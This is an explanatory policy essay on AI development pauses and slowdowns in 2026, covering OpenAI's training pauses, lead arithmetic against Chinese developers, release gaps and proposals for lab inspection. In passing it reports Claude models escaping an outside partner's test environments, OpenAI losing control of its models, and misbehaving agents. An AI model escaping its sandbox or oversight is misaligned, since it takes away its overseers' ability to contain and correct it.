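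OpenAI adopted these improvements without a law requiring them, but most of them concern containment. A company can train a model offline, watch it closely and be ready to stop it within seconds, while still trying to make its next model as capable as possible, as soon as possible.

### Did anything slow down?

The question is hard to answer partly because company leaders use "pacing" loosely. Amodei wrote that it means taking adequate time to align and safeguard models, and having outsiders confirm this. By that definition, OpenAI was pacing its work when it moved its training offline, even if its models improved as quickly as before. If slowing down means deliberately making progress at a lower rate, companies have done much less of it.

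The companies' statements are the best-documented evidence, and they show a change of opinion. In 2023 no leader of a frontier lab would sign a call for a pause, but in 2026 four called for a slower pace on the same day. Nobody can check whether any company has slowed down, though, because none has publicly said how fast it would otherwise have progressed and how far below that rate it intends to stay.

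OpenAI's stops were real but brief. The two-week pause and the eleven days in September add up to 25 days. Even if all work at OpenAI had ceased on those days, the company would have lost about 7% of a year. A developer that doubled its speed and then stopped for 25 days would still make 1.86 times as much progress in a year as it used to. The hold on OpenAI's largest training run may have delayed the company more than either pause, but OpenAI didn't say in its August post how long it expected the hold to last.

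No rival is publicly known to have stopped frontier training because OpenAI did. The closest case is in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报. It says that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability teams, froze some of its reinforcement learning environments and paused non-essential training. The report presents this as a response to Anthropic's own incidents, in which Claude models had escaped from test environments run by an outside partner. It doesn't give the pause's date or duration, and a company can decide for itself which training is essential. If the report is right, two companies with similar problems responded in similar ways, which looks more like correlated incentives than imitation.

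OpenAI's pauses, unsurprisingly, didn't spread. Both times, OpenAI was repairing its own systems, which gave its competitors no reason to stop and may have given them a chance to win its customers. It restarted when it was satisfied with the repairs, without first asking anyone else to stop. Amodei, however, wrote that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it. If the companies had taken this literally, several would have paused in August.

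The evidence suggests that progress across the field has sped up. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast by October as it had up to late 2025, and OpenAI's pretraining loss had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as in the years before. Both figures mostly reflect work that began before 12 September, so neither is a fair test of what the leaders promised that day. Berkowitz noted that Chinese developers had not changed their minds in a comparable way.

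Progress can also accelerate and still be slower than it would have been without restraint. Suppose help from AI would have made a company 2.2 times as fast as last year, but extra caution kept it to 2 times. An outsider would see only that its speed had doubled. METR could not tell, even from inside Anthropic, whether the true speed-up was 1.3-fold or 3-fold, so it could not have detected an effect this small. Restraint may therefore have slowed progress slightly, but nobody has shown that it did.

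### Regulatory capture, elections and share sales

Sacks and others suspect that the companies never meant to slow down. The companies' own requests lend some support to the charge of regulatory capture. Amodei called on governments to require other frontier companies to admit evaluators, as Anthropic had already promised to do, so Anthropic would lose little from the requirement. A limit on the speed of AI development could also help the leading companies by keeping rivals from overtaking them.

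Yet the rules companies have proposed would apply mainly to themselves. The law OpenAI wanted would cover only a handful of well-resourced laboratories, so it would not burden most start-ups. OpenAI had also paused its training and accepted the cost of monitoring before any law required it to, which a company that only wanted to hold back its rivals would have had no reason to do. The charge that companies support limits to hurt their rivals is therefore weaker against OpenAI's two pauses than against a limit that the leading companies design themselves.

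Berkowitz suggested that the companies may have been trying to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms, a related motive that fits the evidence better. Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal, so promising a gentler slowdown was an obvious defence. Companies with that motive could still keep their promise. The biologists of 1974 also wanted to keep politicians out, and they did stop their experiments. But their moratorium specified which experiments would stop, whereas the September statements gave no specifics.

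The timing partly supports the suspicion about the election. The four leaders spoke about seven weeks before the midterms, when legislators had just realised that they could win votes by attacking AI companies. But the July statement and OpenAI's first pause came earlier, and an accident determined the date of its second pause. The companies also continued their efforts after the vote on 3 November. OpenAI published its new safeguards on the 18th and its loss figures on the 22nd. A pure election stunt would have ended sooner, though what continued was mostly talk, disclosure and better security.

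Altman said in an interview released on 12 September that OpenAI would not go public that year, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. A company gives up more by delaying a large share sale than by endorsing an essay, so the delay is stronger evidence of caution. But Altman may have had other reasons, since OpenAI had just lost control of its models and was short of computing power, which would have made its shares harder to sell. Anthropic continued to prepare its own share sale. A reputation for responsibility might help that sale, but a believable promise to grow more slowly would reduce what investors would pay. Anthropic's call for a slowdown could therefore raise its share price only if investors ignored the call while the public believed it.

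The companies have mostly failed Sacks's test, since none had announced a lower rate of progress by early December. But the test doesn't distinguish cynical companies from sincere ones in an assurance game, because a developer that truly wanted to slow down, provided its rivals did too, would also have given speeches, asked for government help and kept training. A sincere developer would also have an interest in letting rivals see what it was doing, while a bluffing company would rather avoid this. Anthropic let METR's staff examine its internal data, and both companies published their loss curves. These steps are some evidence of sincerity, though Anthropic redacted much of what METR found most informative, and neither company has yet given up a lead to prove its good faith.

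## Do these mechanisms allow a full pause or only a slowdown?

When developers hold back together, those that don't join get a chance to catch up. If the group will hold back only while it stays ahead, how long it can do so depends on the size of its lead and how fast the others can advance without it.

### How much time a lead can buy

Suppose the leaders are *L* months ahead, counted in months of progress at full speed, and cut their own speed to a fraction *s* of full speed. In a pause, *s* is 0. The followers normally progress as fast as the leaders, but a share *c* of their progress comes from copying them, and that share slows down when the leaders do. The followers' speed is therefore (1 − *c*) + *cs*. Subtracting the leaders' speed gives the rate at which the lead shrinks:

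(1 − *c*) + *cs* − *s* = (1 − *c*)(1 − *s*).

The lead lasts *L*/((1 − *c*)(1 − *s*)) months. In each of those months, the leaders fall 1 − *s* months behind where they would have been at full speed. By the time the followers draw level, the leaders have gained a delay of *L*/(1 − *c*) months. For a lead of six months, the results are:

| Share of followers' progress that depends on copying | Leaders' speed | Months until followers draw level | Delay gained, in months |
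|---|---|---|---|
| None | Full pause | 6 | 6 |
| None | Half speed | 12 | 6 |
| Half | Full pause | 12 | 12 |
| Half | Half speed | 24 | 12 |

The leaders can use their lead to pause or to slow down. The total delay is the same either way, but the lead lasts longer if they slow down. A pause gives safety researchers all of the extra time at once, to study models that have stopped changing, while a slowdown spreads it out so that they can also study newer models, which may have problems the older ones lacked.

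The formula treats copying as immediate. If the followers are still working through what the leaders published six months ago, a pause won't slow them until they catch up, and the delay in the third row would be 6 months instead of 12. The formula also treats full speed as constant, but AI is speeding up AI research. If everyone's full speed doubled, the followers would close a six-month gap in three months. The leaders would also probably speed up again before their lead reached zero. A company determined to stay two months ahead could give up only four months of a six-month lead.

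Holdouts in the United States are a more urgent problem than holdouts abroad, because the top American developers are probably closer to one another in capability than to their Chinese rivals. If one American developer was only a month behind and refused to slow down, the others could pause for only a month before it caught up.

### How far ahead are American developers?

The best Chinese models are probably three to six months behind the best American ones. That estimate comes from *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?*, a LessWrong post that also reports Hassabis putting the gap at about six months. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), an analysis for the research group Forethought, also describes the American lead in research as a few months. These figures are rough because a developer can be six months behind in one ability and two in another, and either country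 may have better models than it has released.

According to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), Amodei wrote in September that democracies can slow down only by the length of American companies' lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slowed by more, those projects could pull ahead, and he feared that China could then dominate democracies militarily. This corresponds to the formula's case with no copying, where the delay equals the lead.

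By that rule, a six-month lead can't provide the extra "year or two" that Amodei hoped to use for alignment research. The followers would have to depend on copying for half of their progress for the lead to provide one year, and for three-quarters for it to provide two. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), a response from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Since the American lead is much shorter than that, Lifland concludes that making the risk that small would probably also take an agreement with China.

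Critics of Amodei's rule disagree about whether it slows development too much or too little. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, objects to slowing down at all. Bauschard accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but argues that a lead of a few months matters only if it lets one country do something the other can't counter. Turning a better model into a fleet of drones, for example, also takes minerals, factories, energy and trained engineers. Bauschard also warns that an overwhelming American lead might make China think it is running out of time to act, and cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics that Beijing might then move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort. If Bauschard is right, leaders could safely let their lead shrink further than Amodei allows, at least in abilities with no immediate military use.

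### The lead in computing power

Parrack thinks the American lead in research matters less than the lead in computing power. The United States has about nine times as much computing power as China, but more developers share it, so a leading American lab has only about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Research doesn't speed up in proportion to computing power, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Parrack roughly estimates that the American lab could do research 1.9 times as fast if both labs had equally capable AI.

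If followers were slower than the leaders, a slowdown would be much more attractive than a pause. A follower that copied nothing would move at about 53% of the leaders' full speed. If the leaders paused, they would lose a six-month lead in a little over 11 months. If they instead slowed to 53%, they would keep it. After two years, they would have delayed their own progress by the same 11 months and would still be six months ahead.

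At 53% of the leaders' speed, Chinese developers would fall nearly six months further behind every year, but they have stayed within months of the leaders. Either computing power has mattered less so far than Parrack's estimate implies, or copying has made up the difference. Parrack expects computing power to matter more as AI does more of the research.

Parrack argues that even if the two countries' models became equally good, the United States could run far more of them. Suppose China spent half of its one unit of computing power on research, and the United States spent the same amount out of its nine. China would have 0.5 units left to run its models for companies and the military, and the United States would have 8.5, or 17 times as much.

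This advantage depends on limiting Chinese labs' access to American chips. Huawei will have only 4% of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026 and 2% in 2027, according to an analysis cited in an Anthropic policy paper. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment* reports that the company says smuggled chips and access to American computing power in foreign data centers have still helped Chinese labs stay close. In Senate testimony for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) called access to chips and chipmaking tools the most significant factor the United States can control. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it would gain commercially from tighter export controls, but Parrack's argument for a slowdown also depends on those controls working. If they failed, the United States could lose its advantage in speed and be left with a lead of a few months.

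Modest safety measures would use up very little of America's lead over China. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from a tenfold American lead in computing power and estimates that safety advocates' concrete demands would affect the race by perhaps 1–2%. The estimate excludes a pause, because most people who want one want China to pause too.

### Do Chinese developers depend on American ones?

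*America First*, a newsletter article, asks whether the United States could slow AI development worldwide by slowing its own. On a simplified view, American labs advance the frontier and Chinese labs distill their models, meaning they train their own models on the American models' output. The article suggests that if Chinese progress depends on American progress, slower American releases might slow both countries without a treaty. Its main example is Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, which it says definitely borrows something from American models.

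The article also gives reasons to doubt its argument. Chinese labs invented several techniques that American labs now use, and they stay within months of the frontier with much less computing power. The article calls the argument speculation and proposes measuring how much of each foreign model's ability comes from American models.

Even an accurate measurement of how much the followers rely on copying might lead us to overestimate how much a pause would slow them. A company that could do its own research may still distill a rival's model because distilling is cheaper. If American models stopped improving, Chinese developers would probably move people and chips to their own experiments. Copying could account for half of the progress in a recent model but much less a year into a pause.

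Theft would be worse for the leaders than distillation, since a rival that stole their best model could erase their whole lead in a day. Parrack argues that American labs are not on course to protect themselves against a government, and that slowing down would give them time to do so. This is a good reason for the leaders to slow down even if nobody else does, because rivals get some of the benefit when a lab that can't keep its secrets moves faster.

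Open-weight models make it easier for new developers to catch up with the leaders. Once Moonshot has released Kimi K3, a developer in any country can build on it, and nobody can withdraw it. A slowdown agreed by every company near the frontier could therefore fail because of a newcomer that started from an open model. But openness also helps the leaders, because if a follower published a better model than theirs, they could study it and resume from there, whereas a secret project might overtake them without their knowing.

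### Does China have the same reasons to hold back?

An AI system that escaped human control or helped terrorists make a weapon would threaten China wherever it was built. Chinese and American leaders therefore have related incentives to hold back, though not necessarily equally strong ones. In the models of unequal rivals, the country that is behind has more reason to keep going, because a pause would keep it there.

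Chinese companies have made safety promises much like the American ones. In December 2024, 17 of them, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed voluntary commitments organised by a Chinese industry association. They promised, among other things, to set up safety teams and test their models, which a company can do while developing at full speed. In July 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework with "red lines" that models should not cross. Zhipu's missing policy and Chinese companies' low grades in this summer's safety index suggest a weak record so far, but some Western companies did no better.

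Officially, Beijing has sounded more worried than Washington. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping said AI must develop under human control when he visited Washington in September 2026, while President Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity. But Chinese leaders have also spoken out against "new historical injustices" in AI, according to *America First*. They could see a limit that froze both countries in their current positions as such an injustice.

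The same visit produced the first standing arrangement between the two countries for AI accidents. In nearly identical announcements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), both governments say they will hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits and set up a channel for reporting incidents to each other. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026). China called the dialogue an "important pathway" (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026).

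The AI dialogue between the US and China doesn't commit either country to slow down, as *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) points out. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also reports that Trump had been reluctant to add guardrails in September because he wanted to preserve American leadership. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said publicly who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert.

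A hotline still makes restraint a little easier. If an American model attacked Chinese computers by accident, a quick warning could keep Beijing from treating the attack as an act of war. Beijing would also learn that American developers had lost control of a model, which could lead both countries to raise their estimates of the danger. However, a government that feared looking weak might not use the hotline.

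A joint slowdown might also benefit both countries economically. The blog Continuations argues that businesses are years away from making full use of current models, so slowing down together would let revenue catch up with spending. China could use the time to build domestic demand, and the United States could fix its energy policy. Companies keep buying chips as if they disagreed, but the blog describes a coordination problem in which each company would keep buying even if it agreed.

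### A full stop or small steps

The economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic argument for simple, conspicuous limits. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he described asking people where and when they would meet someone in New York if the two couldn't communicate. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. These choices stood out, though they were no better than the alternatives, and people expected others to notice them too. Schelling called such choices focal points.

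Thomas Schelling's *Arms and Influence* (1966) argues that armies that both have poison gas can settle on using none without negotiating, because each can see what "none" means. They could hardly settle on using some, since they would have to work out how much, where and against whom. Similarly, "no training runs above this size" is clearer than "30% slower than you would otherwise have gone". The United States and China drew one such line for AI in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

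Schelling also recognised that once somebody crosses a bright line, there may be no obvious place to stop before the next one. If a pause ended because one developer resumed training, the others would have no natural reason to settle for half speed.

In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed that one side in the Cold War announce a small concession, carry it out on schedule whether or not the other side had promised anything, and invite a response. If the other side responded, the next concession could be larger, but each had to be small enough that the side making it could still defend itself if the other took advantage. President Kennedy did something similar in June 1963 when he announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as others did not. The test ban treaty followed within two months, but the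 Cuban missile crisis had badly frightened both countries, so they might have agreed anyway.

The exchange of loss curves between OpenAI and Anthropic fits Osgood's description fairly well. Anthropic's recent commitment to try a 14-day waiting period before it uses a new model for AI research also fits fairly well, because the company would lose little if nobody else did the same.

Cheating on a slowdown gains a developer less than cheating on a pause, but this doesn't by itself make cooperation more stable, because the later losses shrink too. In the earlier repeated game, a developer gained 2 by cheating once and then lost 2 a quarter, so it had to value the next quarter at least half as much as the present one. If a slowdown has a tenth of the effect of a pause, the developer gains 0.2 by cheating and loses 0.2 a quarter afterwards, so the threshold is still a half.

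The main advantage of a slowdown over a full pause is that a developer can learn whether to trust its rivals at less risk. If it trusts the wrong rival once, it loses a tenth of what it would have lost by pausing, and it can try again later with better information. A developer that stopped completely for a year because it misjudged a rival might be unable to compete by the time it found out. Andreoni and Samuelson found in *Building Rational Cooperation* (2006) that people who played a prisoner's dilemma twice did best when the first round had the smaller stakes.

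Each mechanism for restraint works differently with the two forms:

| Mechanism | Full pause | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Shared self-interest | Needs a danger that each developer would avoid alone | Can pay for itself by preventing accidents |
| Imitation | Easy to see, expensive to copy | Cheap to copy, hard to see |
| Reputation | A breach is obvious, but a long pause may cost more than a good name is worth | Approval may cover the cost, but "pacing" can mean almost anything |
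| Distributed enforcement | Employees can report that a run has started | Critics have to agree on how fast is too fast |
| Conditional pledges | Need only a date and a list of banned activities | Need a shared measure of speed |

OpenAI's pause in September is the clearest example of self-interest leading to a full stop, and it ended as soon as the company was satisfied with its repairs. The self-interested case for slowing down is broader. Parrack points out that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and that it has told more than 100 organisations about misbehaving agents. A developer that moved more steadily might lose no time overall. But this argument gives a developer no reason to slow down once its systems are secure, even if its next model would be dangerous in some other way.

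Most of the difficulties with a slowdown arise because outsiders can't observe it. METR could not have distinguished a 20% slowdown at Anthropic from no slowdown. Developers can avoid this problem by defining a slowdown by clear limits, such as a minimum wait before a certain step or a cap on the chips used for research. Outsiders can then check a date or a quantity without working out how fast the company would otherwise have gone.

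### Longer gaps between releases

*What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?* proposes a slowdown in which each lab leaves a minimum gap between its frontier releases. A frontier release is the first public deployment of a model above an agreed level of capability or computing power. The gap would start close to the present one and grow by, say, two weeks after each release, until it reached a ceiling such as 12 or 24 weeks. Labs would use the extra time for outside testing and for publishing what they had learned about the risks. If a lab broke the arrangement, the others could shorten their gaps again.

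Release dates are public, so anyone could check whether companies are complying. According to the post, Chinese companies might join because a few weeks' delay would matter little to companies already months behind. The post compares the plan to nuclear arms control, where the superpowers first agreed on ceilings and later made cuts over several years. Those agreements were treaties, however, while the post expresses the hope that labs could start without government help.

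A gradual start makes the plan easier to accept but slow to take effect. Suppose a lab now releases a frontier model every six weeks and makes each gap two weeks longer than the last. The gap would reach 12 weeks after three releases, which would take 30 weeks. Reaching a 24-week gap would take 144 weeks, or almost three years. That may be far too slow if AI takes over most AI research in the next year or two.

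The larger weakness is that release dates reveal little about what a lab does internally. A developer could wait 24 weeks to release a model while using it every day to build the next one. The Hugging Face attack happened during testing, before customers had the models involved, so longer gaps between releases would not have prevented it. Longer gaps would give rivals less to distill. *America First* suggests that American labs might therefore slow the public frontier while keeping their lead, because their internal progress need not slow as much. That would help a country that mainly fears its rivals, but it would do little to reduce the risk of losing control of an unreleased model.

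Waiting periods for research use address this problem more directly. In November, Amodei proposed that a significantly more capable model should not help build future models for the first 60 to 90 days. Lifland's group modelled the effect, generously assuming that the rule began in January 2027 and covered every improvement. The median delay was about two months for the full automation of AI research, and three and a half to five months for AI that could do nearly all white-collar work. With a 14-day wait throughout this period, the delays were about two weeks and four weeks respectively. All these estimates are highly uncertain.

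The 60-to-90-day rule would fit within a six-month lead even if Chinese developers ignored it, and a 14-day rule would fit easily. But a company would find the longer rule much harder to adopt alone, because an American rival might be only weeks behind. The longer rule would also require embedded evaluators or something similar, since outsiders can't see which model an engineer is using.

### Would progress jump when a pause ended?

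Developers that stop training can still collect chips and ideas, and then use them all at once when the pause ends. Suppose a company stops training for a year, but its other work continues and yields half of its usual progress. When training resumes, the company makes up six months of progress in a few weeks. The pause has delayed its progress by only six months, and the public has little time to notice new dangers during the catch-up.

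The company also has a competitive reason to do this. If every developer restarts on the same day, the one that has stored up the most will take the lead. A pause on training could therefore become a race to prepare for its end.

Lifland's estimates suggest that pausing only one activity causes little delay. Postponing a pretraining run by six weeks while other research continued would push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which implies that the company would recover more than nine-tenths of the lost time. Lifland thought this estimate was slightly too low. A two-week waiting period on every new model sounds less drastic but would cause a much longer delay.

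Developers could restrict research as well as training. Most ideas about AI have to be tested in experiments, which require chips. Lifland favors a cap on the computing power that companies can use for AI research, and Parrack gives such a cap as an example of pacing. Companies could keep using their other chips to serve customers, so the cap would cost them less than a complete stop. Researchers could still come up with ideas, and a company might disguise experiments as ordinary use, but fewer tested ideas would be ready to use when the restrictions ended.

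Supporters of a pause can also point out that a jump only brings developers back towards where they would have been. On these assumptions, the world still reaches dangerous models later than it would have without a pause, and may have better monitoring by then. The danger comes from passing through several levels of capability too quickly. Developers could reduce this danger by restarting in stages, for example by limiting the size of their first runs and testing each model before starting a larger one.

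The rule for ending a pause also affects how much developers stockpile. If they know it will end on 1 June, they can order chips to arrive by then. If it ends only when monitoring reaches an agreed standard, a company that wants to resume has a reason to assign staff to improve monitoring. It might still stockpile chips, but keeping expensive chips unused for an unknown period is a poor investment.

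A steady slowdown has less of this problem because developers use new ideas as they find them. Longer gaps between releases would still make each release a bigger step for the public.

### Do voluntary limits make treaties more likely?

Voluntary restraint can prepare for a binding agreement. The nuclear test moratorium broke down, but the countries that had observed it signed a treaty two years later, and AI companies' voluntary policies became a foundation for several laws. Under Lifland's plan, the United States would stop AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that it was serious, then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China was determined to race regardless, the United States would resume research as slowly as it could without losing.

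Amodei opposes a pause but has welcomed the hotline, and he wants to pursue coordination with China while keeping export controls on chips. A pause would be more convincing to China because it would require a large sacrifice from the United States, but it would also give up the lead that gives China a reason to bargain. Export controls protect that lead, but China may take them as evidence that a joint slowdown is meant to keep it behind.

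Voluntary restraint can also weaken the demand for law. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, modelled companies that clean up just enough that campaigning for regulation isn't worth the public's effort. They found that American companies cut their toxic emissions more where more people belonged to conservation groups, and so the threat of regulation was greater. The public doesn't necessarily lose, since it gets some improvement without a political fight. But companies have no reason to do more than they need to do to prevent regulation, and may do less when the threat fades.

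Rules without penalties can fail to achieve even their own goals. After the Bhopal disaster of 1984, chemical companies in North America adopted a safety and environmental programme called Responsible Care. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, found that its American members improved their environmental performance more slowly than other chemical companies. An AI accord that companies can join without changing what they do may likewise attract those that mainly want the credit. This supports Karpf, who doubts that the AI industry should police itself and thinks regulation has to change what companies find profitable.

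The outcome probably depends on what the companies ask for while they hold back. Amodei has asked for a law containing the rules Anthropic is trying out. A company that does this makes it harder for legislators to say voluntary action is enough, while one that cites its good behavior as a reason not to legislate makes it easier. Similarly, the hotline could get officials used to talking about AI, or it could let both governments say they have dealt with the problem.

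A formal agreement could do much more. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, proposes "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's frontier companies. They could question employees, examine the hardware and read internal messages, work logs, code and records of computing use, but not change anything. AI companies already record most of this for their own purposes. Trusted AI systems could search these records and report suspicious activity to the inspectors.

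With that much access, inspectors could enforce rules that outsiders can't check from release dates or data center size. They could look at the jobs using the most chips and stop AI systems from designing their successors without human supervision. They could also limit reinforcement learning that makes models more capable while allowing training that makes them safer. To find hidden projects, they would compare chipmakers' sales records with the chips each country had declared, and check satellite images and electricity use.

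The commentary argues that such a deal doesn't have to wait, as skeptics say it must, for monitoring technology that no government can fool and that keeps companies' secrets safe. It says that human inspectors don't need this technology, and that AI companies' secrets leak anyway through departing employees, spies and hackers. It also cites the American and Russian inspectors who counted warheads at each other's bases for more than two decades.

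That comparison is only partly reassuring, because an inspector who reads a company's code and experiment logs could learn a great deal about how to build a better model, which isn't a risk when counting warheads. If the agreement collapsed, the leaders might have lost their research lead. They would still have more chips, so an American government that accepted Parrack's argument could risk inspection more easily than one that relied on being six months ahead.

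The commentary calls whole-lab inspection a matter of political will, and no company could arrange it alone. An American developer can invite METR, for example, but it can't decide by itself to admit inspectors from the Chinese government. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is fairly pessimistic about both regulation within countries and international restraint, though less so about regulation. It adds that political will could change dramatically as AI starts to transform the world. If that happened, companies with embedded evaluators could admit inspectors sooner, because they would already know which records to share and how to protect the rest.
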